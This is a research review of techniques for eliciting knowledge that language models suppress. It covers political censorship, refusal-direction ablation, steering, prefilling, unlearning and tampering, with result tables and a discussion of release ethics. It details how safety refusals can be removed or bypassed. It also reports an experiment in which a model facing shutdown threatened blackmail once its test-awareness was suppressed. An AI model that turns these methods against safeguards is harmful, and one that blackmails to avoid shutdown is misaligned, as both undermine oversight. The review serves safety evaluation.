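Censored models can recite official positions as well as refuse to answer. *R1dacted* (2025) gives an example of each from DeepSeek-R1. The model declined to answer a question about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, and it recited the Chinese government's position when asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement.

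Some models reveal knowledge in one language that they withhold in another. In Frank's *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), GLM-Z1 answered all 32 politically sensitive questions accurately and in detail when asked in English, but refused 3 of 16 in Chinese. Reasoning traces are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 used more words related to the prompt in its written reasoning than in its final answers, but a model can repeat words from a question without knowing the answer.

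### Ninety questions and an answer key

The most thorough test is *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, by Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues. They had a language model write 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including Tiananmen, Falun Gong, Tibet and COVID. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and another model scored the answers for accuracy. The researchers kept the 100 lowest-scoring questions, using 10 to tune their techniques and 90 to test them.

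To build the answer key, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model of similar ability, answer each question 20 times. Other language models split its answers into single claims and checked them, and the researchers kept claims that appeared at least three times. This gave more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For a question about why the authorities detained the dissident Liu Xiaobo in 2008, one fact is that Liu helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for political reform.

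The researchers tested Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, collecting ten answers per question with each technique:

- *Refusal-direction ablation* used a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests.
- *Honesty steering* used a vector computed from instructions to give true or false information.
- *Few-shot prompting* placed the model's own truthful answers to unrelated questions before the real question.
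- *Honesty fine-tuning* retrained the model on examples of honesty, such as admitting that an earlier answer was misleading.
- *Text completion* presented the question as part of an ordinary document, without the usual chat formatting.

A language model then marked each fact as mentioned, absent or contradicted in each answer. The table shows the percentage of facts that a model stated correctly more often than it contradicted across ten answers. It includes the two prefilling methods from the experiments with planted secrets.

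| Technique | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 26.5 |
| Refusal-direction ablation | 85.7 | 42.5 |
| Honesty steering | 84.9 | 39.5 |
| Few-shot prompting | 85.9 | 49.7 |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 77.3 | 73.2 |
| Text completion | 85.1 | 60.9 |
| Reply begun for the model | 77.4 | 36.7 |
| User's message begun for the model | 53.6 | 18.4 |

Honesty fine-tuning raised the smaller model's result from about 26% to 73%. None of the training examples concerned censored topics, so the facts must already have been in the weights. The larger model gave 69% of the facts without any technique, so anyone who asked ten times could have learned most of them. Its four best results are within about one percentage point of each other, too close to rank.

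Starting the user's message and letting the model finish it was among the best methods for recovering planted secrets, but here it did worse than asking directly. The larger model usually finished the message and then wrote another censored answer. A technique's success on planted secrets is evidently a poor guide to whether it will work on a model that someone else trained.

The researchers also tried two text-only methods on three much larger models. The table again gives the percentage of facts recovered over ten answers.

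| Model | No technique | Few-shot prompting | Text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1 | 92.0 | 86.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3 | 87.4 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5 | 67.2 | 80.5 |

These gains required no access to the models' activations. Censorship also varies between developers. Casademunt and colleagues found that GLM, MiMo and Kimi models answered the test questions fairly honestly without any special technique.

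### False answers remained

No technique eliminated false answers. With no intervention, 37% of Qwen3-32B's answers contradicted at least one reference fact. Text completion reduced this to 17%, the lowest rate for that model. The rate for GPT-4.1 mini was 4%.

In the smaller model, ablation cut refusals from 18% to 1% but raised the share of answers with a contradiction from 45% to 58%. The model mentioned more true facts per answer but also made more false statements, since removing a refusal does not correct the answer that replaces it. This limitation may matter more in newer models. Frank found that Qwen3-8B refused a quarter of sensitive questions in Chinese, while two Qwen3.5 models refused none and received the maximum score for slanting their answers towards the government's position. A single language model assigned those scores, so they are only a rough guide.

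The fact counts can also make an answer look better than it is. In one answer, Qwen3-32B with honesty steering described how the authorities treated Liu Xiaobo's family after he won the Nobel Peace Prize, but it called his wife, Liu Xia, "Liu Xiaoyu". The answer was scored as having nine reference facts and no contradictions, yet it received only 20 out of 100 on a separate rating of overall accuracy and completeness.

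However, the models could often recognise their own false answers. When Casademunt and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B its answers as if another model had written them, it classified them as true or false with 86% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true answers and on false ones). GPT-4.1 mini scored 92%. An auditor could use such a check to discard some of the false answers that elicitation produces.

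### Looking for the facts inside the model

Sparse autoencoders had worked well on the planted gender secret, but Casademunt and colleagues found no evidence that they helped with censored facts. The researchers took features from an autoencoder trained on general text and described each feature using texts from which they had removed material on sensitive Chinese topics, so that the descriptions wouldn't leak the answers. A few features looked informative, such as one for distributing leaflets that was active on a question about Falun Gong campaigns abroad, but most reflected words already in the text. The researchers don't rule out better results on future models.

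Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) had more success with a related tool in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. A crosscoder learns features for two models together, which helps researchers find features that only one of them has. They compared Qwen3-8B with a Llama model and found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it produced propaganda, and suppressing it produced a more truthful answer about Tiananmen.

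The two results are compatible because the researchers were looking for different things. The crosscoder feature affects whether the model follows the party's account, but it doesn't contain the facts that the party leaves out. As with the refusal direction, the model still has to write the answer. Jiralerspong and Bricken measured political alignment and coherence rather than factual accuracy.

Frank checked the accuracy of models' answers after removing a direction for political sensitivity. In three models, one of them from Microsoft, the number of answers that were at least partly accurate rose from 20 to 24 out of 32. The gain was small, partly because most answers were already at least partly accurate.

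The same approach failed in Qwen3-8B. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and only 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that this model's factual knowledge is entangled with its censorship. But every strength Frank tested subtracted at least twice the activation's component along the direction, which reverses the component instead of deleting it. Subtracting too much may therefore partly explain the wrong events. Jiralerspong and Bricken's results with the same model also suggest that the right intervention can weaken its censorship without destroying its factual knowledge.

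### Making a model honest or making concealment fail

Casademunt and colleagues observe that some of their best techniques seem to work by impairing a model's ability to hide information, without directly encouraging honesty. Few-shot prompting improved answers noticeably even when the earlier conversation was random chat. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and answers, also made the model more truthful, although fine-tuning on honesty data worked better.

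One control complicates this explanation. When the researchers kept the Alpaca questions but replaced the answers with ones from a DeepSeek model, the benefit disappeared. If any further training reduced censorship, both sets of answers should have helped. The original answers may have moved the model towards the behaviour of a less censored one. The ablation result is similarly ambiguous, because the ablated models had also received light fine-tuning to repair damage.

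A model can refuse to explain how to make a weapon without saying anything false, so a technique that only made it honest would not change that refusal. A technique that makes the model fail to conceal what it knows could also weaken the refusal. If filling the context with unrelated conversation weakens censorship, it may weaken safety refusals for the same reason.

### From censored history to dangerous knowledge

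Newspapers, books and encyclopedias in many languages describe Tiananmen, so the main facts are repeated many times in a model's training data. Detailed instructions for causing serious harm are probably rarer, and developers may filter them out. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, note that steering can only bring out knowledge a model already has. They found that Qwen3 models still held a good deal of knowledge about censored subjects, and they doubt that developers could completely remove such topics from modern training data. Their argument about removal is strongest for widely covered subjects.

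Historical facts are also useful one at a time. A reader who learns 12 of 17 facts about a protest has learned a lot, but someone following a technical procedure may fail because of one wrong step. If a model had an independent 86% chance of getting each step of a ten-step procedure right, it would get all ten right only 22% of the time. Pooling ten answers would not solve this unless the person could tell which version of each step was correct.

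Copyright refusals are a useful comparison because they protect long, exact passages. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Suppressing it made the model willing to attempt the text, but in most cases the model invented the content instead of recalling it accurately, and its writing became much less coherent.

The choice of questions also limits the comparison. When Casademunt and colleagues selected their questions, they scored a refusal 50 out of 100 for accuracy and a false answer close to 0, so questions that Qwen3-32B always refused ranked behind those it often answered falsely. They wanted questions with a mixture of true and false answers, and they expect ablation to do much better on questions that a model always refuses. Harmful requests resemble those excluded questions, so the study may understate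 how well ablation gets models to answer harmful requests and overstate how accurate the answers would be.

### The technique cannot judge the reason for suppression

The ablation in this study used a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests. None of this material was political, yet the ablation helped the models describe Chinese history more truthfully. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the same operation produced unsafe answers to harmful requests. The calculation includes no information about whether the developer had a good reason to suppress an answer.

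Researchers can make an intervention more selective. García-Ferrero and colleagues built steering vectors from examples of politically sensitive questions and ordinary requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that three Qwen models refused before and after steering.

| Model | Political, before | Political, after | Harmful, before | Harmful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion parameters | 92 | 24 | 99 | 99 |
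| 4 billion, reasoning | 81 | 35 | 98 | 78 |
| 4 billion, standard | 89 | 33 | 99 | 55 |

In the largest model, the best of eight steering configurations removed most political refusals and left safety refusals intact. The other seven lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests to between 81% and 92%. The two kinds of refusal were harder to separate in the small models. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that smaller models represent them more similarly, although Frank found the political and safety directions nearly perpendicular in four of five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters.

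Even a perfectly selective vector would separate only the categories that people had chosen. A vector that removes censorship can also add it. When García-Ferrero and colleagues applied theirs in reverse, the large model's refusals of questions about world politics rose from 25% to nearly 50%, with little effect on general requests. One of these questions was whether Britain's National Health Service was collapsing.

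People may also disagree about which refusals count as censorship. García-Ferrero and colleagues did not aim to eliminate all political refusals, because some of their test questions could be seen as incitement to insurrection. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models refused requests to help organise people much more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the activity was lawful, peaceful and supportive of the government. A developer might defend such refusals as a way to prevent unrest, while a critic would call them political control.

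Political censorship can also inflate safety scores. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models assist with information operations, found that Chinese models complied less than most Western ones. After a further test with 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, it concluded that censorship explained part of the results for two Chinese developers. An evaluator who counted every refusal as a success would have mistaken some of this censorship for safety training.

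## Whether edited or unlearned knowledge can be recovered

Censorship and safety training leave much of the withheld knowledge in a model's weights. Developers can also try to remove the knowledge by altering a finished model's weights, or prevent the model from learning it by leaving the material out of the training text. If either method works, techniques for eliciting hidden knowledge can't recover the material because the weights don't contain it.

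### Facts edited out of a model

Model editing makes a small, calculated change to the weights of one or a few feed-forward layers so that the model answers a particular question differently. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used it in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?* to delete general-knowledge facts one at a time from GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters. They chose facts with one-token answers that the model originally gave correctly, and edited it to give a meaningless reply instead. The edits were almost completely effective, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell by less than one percentage point.

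The researchers looked for the deleted answers by applying the logit lens to several intermediate layers. One method collected the highest-ranked words from each layer, and another collected words whose probability rose or fell sharply between neighbouring layers. Each method listed up to 20 candidates and succeeded if the deleted answer was among them. The better method succeeded for 38% of the facts, or 18% when limited to a single candidate.

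Patil and colleagues allow 20 guesses because a leak can do harm even if the attacker doesn't know which candidate is right. Someone breaking into an account can try each one, and someone harassing a person can write to several possible email addresses. A person who has asked a company to delete their address is also unlikely to be satisfied if it still appears on a list of 20. Allowing 20 guesses makes more sense for information that is easy to check than for a technical procedure. Some of the 38% may also be luck, because when the answer is a country or a language, 20 plausible words will sometimes include it even if the model never knew the fact.

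The most effective defence extended the edit to the intermediate layers, so that the logit lens spread its probability over as many words as possible. This cut the logit lens's success rate from 38% to 2.4%. But the researchers also reworded the question and sampled the edited model's answers, which requires no access to its internals. This recovered 29% of the facts before the defence and 28% after it, and 19% of a second set of facts despite the defence. The defence evidently hid many answers from the logit lens without removing them. Including reworded questions in the edit helped only when the edit was strong enough to damage the model's other knowledge.

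The logit lens methods succeeded about 63% of the time on Llama 2, but the edits were less effective in that model and had only partly deleted some of the facts. The defence reduced the logit lens success rate to below 5%, although rewording the prompt still worked for 53% of the facts.

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, studied edits that replace one fact with another, such as the name of the current US president. The edited models gave the new answer to a plain question but often gave the old one if it was mentioned before the question. With two of the seven editing methods, this happened in more than 70% of tests that began with an encyclopedia summary about the old answer. That rate overstates the problem, because the researchers built the test from cases that had already shown the behaviour. The prompt also contains the old answer,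 so this technique wouldn't help someone who didn't already know it.

In their analysis, the old answer ranked below the new one in the early layers. Attention blocks in later layers then added information about the old answer, though they may have copied some of it from the prompt. A search for the deleted fact that covered only the early layers could have missed it.

### Unlearning and tampering

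Unlearning usually targets a whole subject. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to remove knowledge of dual-use biology from Llama 3 8B. They measured the result with multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

The researchers then tried 11 elicitation methods. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model itself by disturbing its activations, deleting some of its weights or retraining it briefly. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions for the original model and four of the eight unlearning methods. Guessing would score 25%. The last column gives a score out of 10 for general conversation.

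| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt method | Best tampering method | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Making hazardous text less probable | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Pushing activations towards a random vector | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit-breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Training against simulated tampering | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

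Changing the prompt recovered fairly little. Tampering raised accuracy to 57–71% for seven of the eight methods. Retraining was especially effective, although it used at most 16 updates to the weights and 128 passages of text. A single update raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the methods. Only the method that trained against simulated tampering largely withstood retraining, and the resulting model could barely hold a conversation.

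As with the password-locked models, such quick recovery suggests that most of the knowledge was still in the weights. Some of the increase may come from test-taking skill. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the same test, but the seven retrained models scored well above that.

Che and colleagues also tested nine existing versions of Llama 3 8B on harmful requests. Developers had trained eight of them to refuse and the ninth to comply. Tampering got past the safety training in all eight refusing models, and retraining again tended to work better than changing the prompt.

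Evaluators can also use tampering to assess closed models, whose users can change only the prompt. Evaluators can't try every prompt, so a model could behave worse than anything they find. Che and colleagues compare tampering to designing a building for several times its expected load. They saved 65 versions of models at different stages of unlearning. In 64 of these, the better of two kinds of retraining recovered at least as much unlearned knowledge as the best of the five prompt methods. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied prompt attacks that it had kept secret from most of the team, and retraining did at least as well as these attacks in 60 of the 65 versions.

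Retraining therefore gives a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit. All 65 versions came from the same original model, so the pattern may be different for other models.

### Unlearning that resists readouts

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FALCON*, report an unlearning method that withstands the logit lens. The method trains a model to move its activations for hazardous text away from their original directions. In the chat model Yi-6B, it reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 65% to 28%. The logit lens recovered little beyond that, and an automated search for better prompts raised accuracy to only 29% after 2,000 rounds.

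However, the main experiments did not include retraining, and resistance to prompts is weak evidence of resistance to retraining. In Che and colleagues' comparison, circuit-breaking also resisted prompts well but failed under tampering. The logit lens result is also hard to interpret, because the training deliberately changes the activations that the logit lens reads. One would therefore expect a poor readout whether or not the knowledge remained in the weights.

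In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied related methods, which usually push activations for hazardous text towards a random vector. They acknowledge that redirecting activations may be "superficial masking" rather than "true erasure". When they pushed the activations along a refusal vector instead, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 59% to 32%, but its refusal rate on harmless instructions rose from 4% to 100%.

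The researchers also trained the model to do the reverse, deleting the refusal component from its activations for hazardous text. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell to 38%, so a developer who measured only hazardous knowledge would have judged this version safer, but refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 98% to 2%.

### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tried to impair a model's ability to write harmful answers without deleting what it knows. They collected harmful answers from a version of each model that no longer refused, then scored every weight by its contribution to those answers:

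score = w · ∂L/∂w

Here w is the weight and L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the harmful answer a low probability. If w is 0.5 and the derivative is −0.2, the score is −0.1. Setting the weight to zero would then raise the loss by about 0.1, so the weight helps to produce the answer.

The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those important for ordinary tasks. They zeroed at most one weight in 100,000, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

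After pruning, harmful answers became much less common in all three main models, even when the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply or disabled its refusals first. With refusals disabled, the pruned models often produced incoherent text in response to harmful requests. Removing weights identified using malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answer depend partly on the same weights. The models mostly kept their general abilities, but they became more cautious and refused more harmless questions about financial advice.

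The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous. Retraining on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, which suggests most of the knowledge was still there. Some restored answers had the form of instructions but no usable content, so either pruning had destroyed some knowledge or retraining had not fully repaired the damage. When Orgad and colleagues tried to prune factual knowledge in the same way, they could not separate it from the model's other abilities.

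Harmful generation was easier to separate from other abilities in models with safety training. Across versions of one model saved during training, the separation at first depended mostly on refusals, and it went beyond them only after the model had trained on comparisons between better and worse responses. Safety training may therefore reorganise how a model produces harmful answers as well as teaching it to refuse. If so, disabling refusals may not fully return a model to its earlier state.

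### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Filtering the training data avoids the need to delete knowledge afterward. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and others on text without documents about dual-use biology. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version passed some of these documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering did not reduce the models' general abilities. On a version of the biology test that reduced the benefit of guessing strategies, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

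The filtered models also withstood far more retraining than unlearned ones. O'Brien and colleagues retrained them on up to 305 million tokens of biology papers over 10,000 steps. They report that filtering held up more than ten times as well as the best defences added after training.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one retraining run of this size costs less than $100, and they treat it as enough to restore the lost performance. The estimate assumes that the attacker has suitable data and knows how to train a model.

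Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit-breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of defences worked when the model was both retrained and given an abstract. The researchers note that a person who can find the right document may not need the model's help. But a model might still help someone understand or combine documents, which these questions did not test.

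Maiwald and colleagues trained protein-sequence models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. As the models grew, those trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. For other proteins, both groups improved almost equally. But in the largest model, filtering clearly worsened mutation predictions for only one viral family, the retroviruses.

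Retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost performance at every model size. The cost rose with model size but reached only about $80 for the largest model.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtered models harder to retrain. They removed medical documents from the training text, then adjusted the weights at regular intervals during training to make some of the removed documents less probable. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

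| Method | 113 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression made the larger model about 20 times harder to retrain than document filtering alone, with little effect on its general performance. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training text.

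All of these figures are far below the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, probably in part because the two studies measured different things. A model can improve at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, but it needs specific facts to answer questions correctly.

### Telling recovery from relearning

When a model can answer a question again after retraining, it may have recovered knowledge that was still in its weights or learned the answer from the new examples. Only recovery shows that unlearning failed to remove the knowledge, though someone who just wants the answer may not care about the difference.

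Retraining a model on text that doesn't contain the answers helps to show whether it had kept the knowledge or learned it during retraining. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, while circuit-breaking quickly stopped working in the unfiltered model. Since the articles were the same, the unfiltered model must have kept knowledge that the filtered ones never had.

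A 2024 experiment by Deeb and Roger, which *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) summarises, retrained models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others. If the facts are independent, learning one should not teach the model another, so improvement on the untrained facts suggests recovery. But retraining might also make the model better at the format of the test. The fairest comparison is with a reference model that never learned any of the facts and receives the same retraining:

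recovery = improvement in the unlearned model − improvement in the reference model

Suppose retraining raises an unlearned model's accuracy on the untrained facts from 25% to 65%, and a reference model's from 25% to 35%. About 30 points of the 40-point improvement would be recovery. *When Forgotten Facts Return* makes this kind of comparison for models that store facts as links between items. The comparison takes much more compute for language models, because someone has to train the reference model from scratch, but filtered and unfiltered models with the same design could be used for it.

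Whether unlearned knowledge returns also depends on the retraining text. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), forgotten answers returned after retraining on sentences with the same form but different names, but not after retraining on text about the same people or things in a different format. An evaluator who used only the second kind of text could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

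More direct evidence of recovery comes from artificial networks where researchers can identify what the weights encode. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), erased knowledge returned after retraining on unrelated material, which moved the weights back almost exactly along the direction erasure had pushed them. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models that had not been through unlearning. During retraining, the models began to get a few facts right that were not in the training examples, and the original model had already shown signs of hidden knowledge of most of them.

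Slow retraining doesn't show that a model had lost the knowledge, although fast retraining suggests that the knowledge remained. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a network on an artificial grammar and then suppressed some of its rules. At the lowest level of the grammar, the network took longer to relearn the rules than an untrained network took to learn them, because it first had to undo the suppression. The same could be true of Glarou and Jaggi's models, so the twentyfold increase in retraining doesn't measure how much medical knowledge they lack.

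To show convincingly that knowledge has been removed, researchers would need to retrain the model and a reference model in the same way and find that the model does no better on facts left out of the retraining. The result should also hold for several kinds of retraining text, for reworded questions and for readouts of the model's internals. Judging by how quickly their scores rose, none of the unlearning methods that left Che and colleagues' models usable would pass this test. Models trained on filtered data come closest, but a filter can miss relevant documents, and a reference model trained with the same filter would learn from the same missed documents.

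## What the authors of these studies released and withheld

Other people could reuse the technique, code, prompts and answers from a study that recovers suppressed content, along with any altered models it makes. In the cases below, researchers were most careful with harmful answers. They usually published the technique and often the code.

### Harmful answers and historical facts

Yang and colleagues took the most precautions. They published average results and short excerpts from DangerLens, but kept the models' full harmful answers and the lists of words from the lens under controlled access. They say someone could use the restricted material to write harmful prompts or retrain a model. They also recommend access controls, logging and institutional review for anyone who handles such outputs or the models that produce them.

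Their ethics section adds that a release "can prioritize" evaluation code, summary tables and records of where the data came from. This describes a policy and doesn't confirm that the code is public. The section also doesn't explain how an outside researcher could apply to see the withheld lists.

Because the prompts covered violence, self-harm, sexual exploitation and hate, the two people who checked the words were warned about the material and allowed to skip items. Their instructions also forbade them to answer the requests or share them.

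Yang and colleagues do not estimate how much the withheld material would help anyone. The full answers could contain instructions, but the published examples from the word lists are ordinary terms such as "phishing". Withholding the lists probably prevents less harm than withholding the answers, although the full lists may include more specific terms.

By contrast, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* released all its prompts, code and transcripts, and its main text has no ethics statement. Releasing everything is easier to justify here because the recovered facts are already in newspapers and encyclopedias. Readers can also check the scoring against the original answers, which they can't do for DangerLens.

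However, the techniques are not specific to Chinese history. The paper reports that they worked even on leading open-weight models and suggests that they may also work on future models. The prompts may therefore be unsafe to publish even if the transcripts they produced are harmless.

To test refusal-direction ablation, the researchers also relied on modified models that others had already made public. Such models are evidently useful to auditors, and a team achieves little by withholding its own version once another team has published one.

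### Publishing a way to remove refusals

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues released code with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* and defend publication in the paper's ethics section. Anyone could already remove refusals from an open-weight model by retraining it. Their method was simpler because it needed no examples of harmful answers, and it cost less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. They accept that this makes misuse slightly easier, but argue that it does not "substantially alter the risk profile" of releasing model weights.

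They also argue that misuse of the models available in 2024 posed a fairly low risk, but that the risk could soon become significant. Publishing evidence that safeguards are fragile, they say, would help researchers reach a consensus and inform policy.

The first argument depends on how many people avoided the older methods because they were difficult. Someone unwilling to collect harmful examples and retrain a model might still use a cheaper method that requires neither. The ethics section gives the cost but no estimate of how many more people would remove refusals as a result.

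The second argument is weaker now, as the researchers expected. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, so the same method could do more harm than it could in 2024.

### LatentQA

*LATENTQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) presents exposing harmful capabilities as a use of its technique. The abstract mentions bioweapon recipes and hacking code.

LatentQA means answering questions about a model's activations in ordinary language. The researchers trained a decoder, which starts as a copy of the model it reads. For example, a model is told to act like a pirate and then asked what colour the sky is. The decoder receives the activations from the sky question, along with a question such as "How will the assistant speak?", and learns to answer "Like a pirate". The training set contained 16,732 items covering goals, personas and facts.

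The decoder then answered questions unlike those in its training. Given the activations for a phrase naming an athlete, it identified the sport 90% of the time, compared with 54% for a probe trained on that task. But the decoder is also a language model, so it may have identified the athlete from the activations and retrieved the sport from its own weights. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the activations encoded the sport.

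In their experiment on harmful capabilities, Pan and colleagues used the decoder as a training signal rather than to read out hidden answers. They changed the model's weights to push it towards malicious personas in biology, chemistry and computing. They then gave the model 30 harmful and 30 harmless requests, and counted by hand the responses that contained harmful knowledge.

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
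|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Altered using the decoder | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The altered model produced harmful material without being asked for it. When asked about its favourite software, it described malware it was supposedly writing. The model had no such project, so some of the content was invented, and the experiment had changed the model's persona as well as its willingness to answer. The main text reports no test of whether the technical answers were correct.

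The paper shortens one answer about a toxin to a list of step headings, with dots in place of the details. This keeps instructions out of the paper, but it doesn't limit what other people can do with the decoder, because the code, training data and trained decoder are public.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that the decoder could elicit harmful capabilities. They chose to publish because they believe better elicitation helps defenders more than attackers. They argue that auditors can use it to forecast risks, while attackers have simpler options, such as retraining a model on harmless data.

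The study of harmless retraining by Cao, Lyu and colleagues supports the point about simpler options. But Pan and colleagues compared their method only with plain prompting, so their experiment doesn't show how much the method adds to retraining. If it adds little, neither attackers nor auditors gain much from the release.

### Anthropic's natural language autoencoders

In 2026, Anthropic released two tools for reading the activations of open-weight models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the first. It consists of two models trained together. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a short text, and a reconstructor uses only that text to produce an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training rewards the pair for making the two match:

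share explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, and ‖ ‖² is a squared distance. If the average squared distance is 10 between the activations and h̄, and 3 between the activations and their reconstructions, the share explained is 0.7. The tools in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Unlike LatentQA, this method needs no questions with known answers, so an auditor doesn't have to know what to ask. But the formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude.

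The tool described general themes more accurately than names and quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. This weakness should limit the tool's value for extracting a dangerous procedure, where exact details matter most.

Anthropic has mainly used the tool to study how models represent their situation. The tool's descriptions suggested that Claude represented itself as being tested in 26% of problems on a standard coding test, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

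Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released the training code and trained versions for several open-weight models, but not the versions they had trained for Claude. Outsiders could not have used those on Claude anyway, because Anthropic does not give customers the model's activations.

Releasing trained versions saves other people the expense of training their own. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, or 576 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per processor-hour, that would cost about $1,400, which both researchers and attackers could probably afford.

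In its announcement, Anthropic discusses errors and running costs as limitations but does not mention misuse. The omission matters because the verbaliser is a retrained copy of the model it reads. It starts with the same stored knowledge, and retraining can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless, so it might state things the original model would refuse to say. This is an inference from the design, and Anthropic reports no test of it there.

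On the page for *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, a released verbaliser, kitft writes that retraining leaves such models useless as general-purpose language models. The page's section on use restrictions covers only a permissive software licence and credit for the training data, with no terms on misuse. The page recorded 1,912 downloads in one month.

### The Jacobian lens

The second tool was the Jacobian lens, which DangerLens later used to look for harmful concepts. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced public code and an interactive demonstration on open-weight models. Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

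The announcement presents the lens as a way to catch misbehaviour and does not discuss its misuse. However, one experiment it describes made a model behave worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovered a plan to shut it down and an executive's affair. Claude never resorted to blackmail, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Claude was still reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed the activation patterns for those words, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail.

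Anthropic treats this result as a warning that a model's good behaviour in tests may depend on the model suspecting that it is being tested. The experiment also shows that someone can use concepts found with the lens to make a model act more harmfully. It concerned blackmail in a staged scenario, so it doesn't establish that the same approach would recover dangerous technical knowledge.

Both tools are available through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals. Neuronpedia (2026) also invites users to train and submit their own natural language autoencoders. Restricting the hosted versions would do little to stop a determined user, because the training code and the underlying models are public.

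### Which precautions were common

| Study or tool | Made public | Withheld or shortened | Discussion of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DangerLens | Average results, short excerpts | Harmful answers, word lists | Yes |
| Censored Chinese models | Prompts, code, transcripts | Nothing stated | None in the main text |
| Refusal-direction ablation | Code, sample answers | Nothing stated | Yes |
| LatentQA | Code, training data, decoder | Details of a harmful answer | Yes |
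| Natural language autoencoders | Code, trained versions, demonstration | Versions for Claude | None in the announcement |
| Jacobian lens | Code, demonstration | Nothing stated | None in the announcement |

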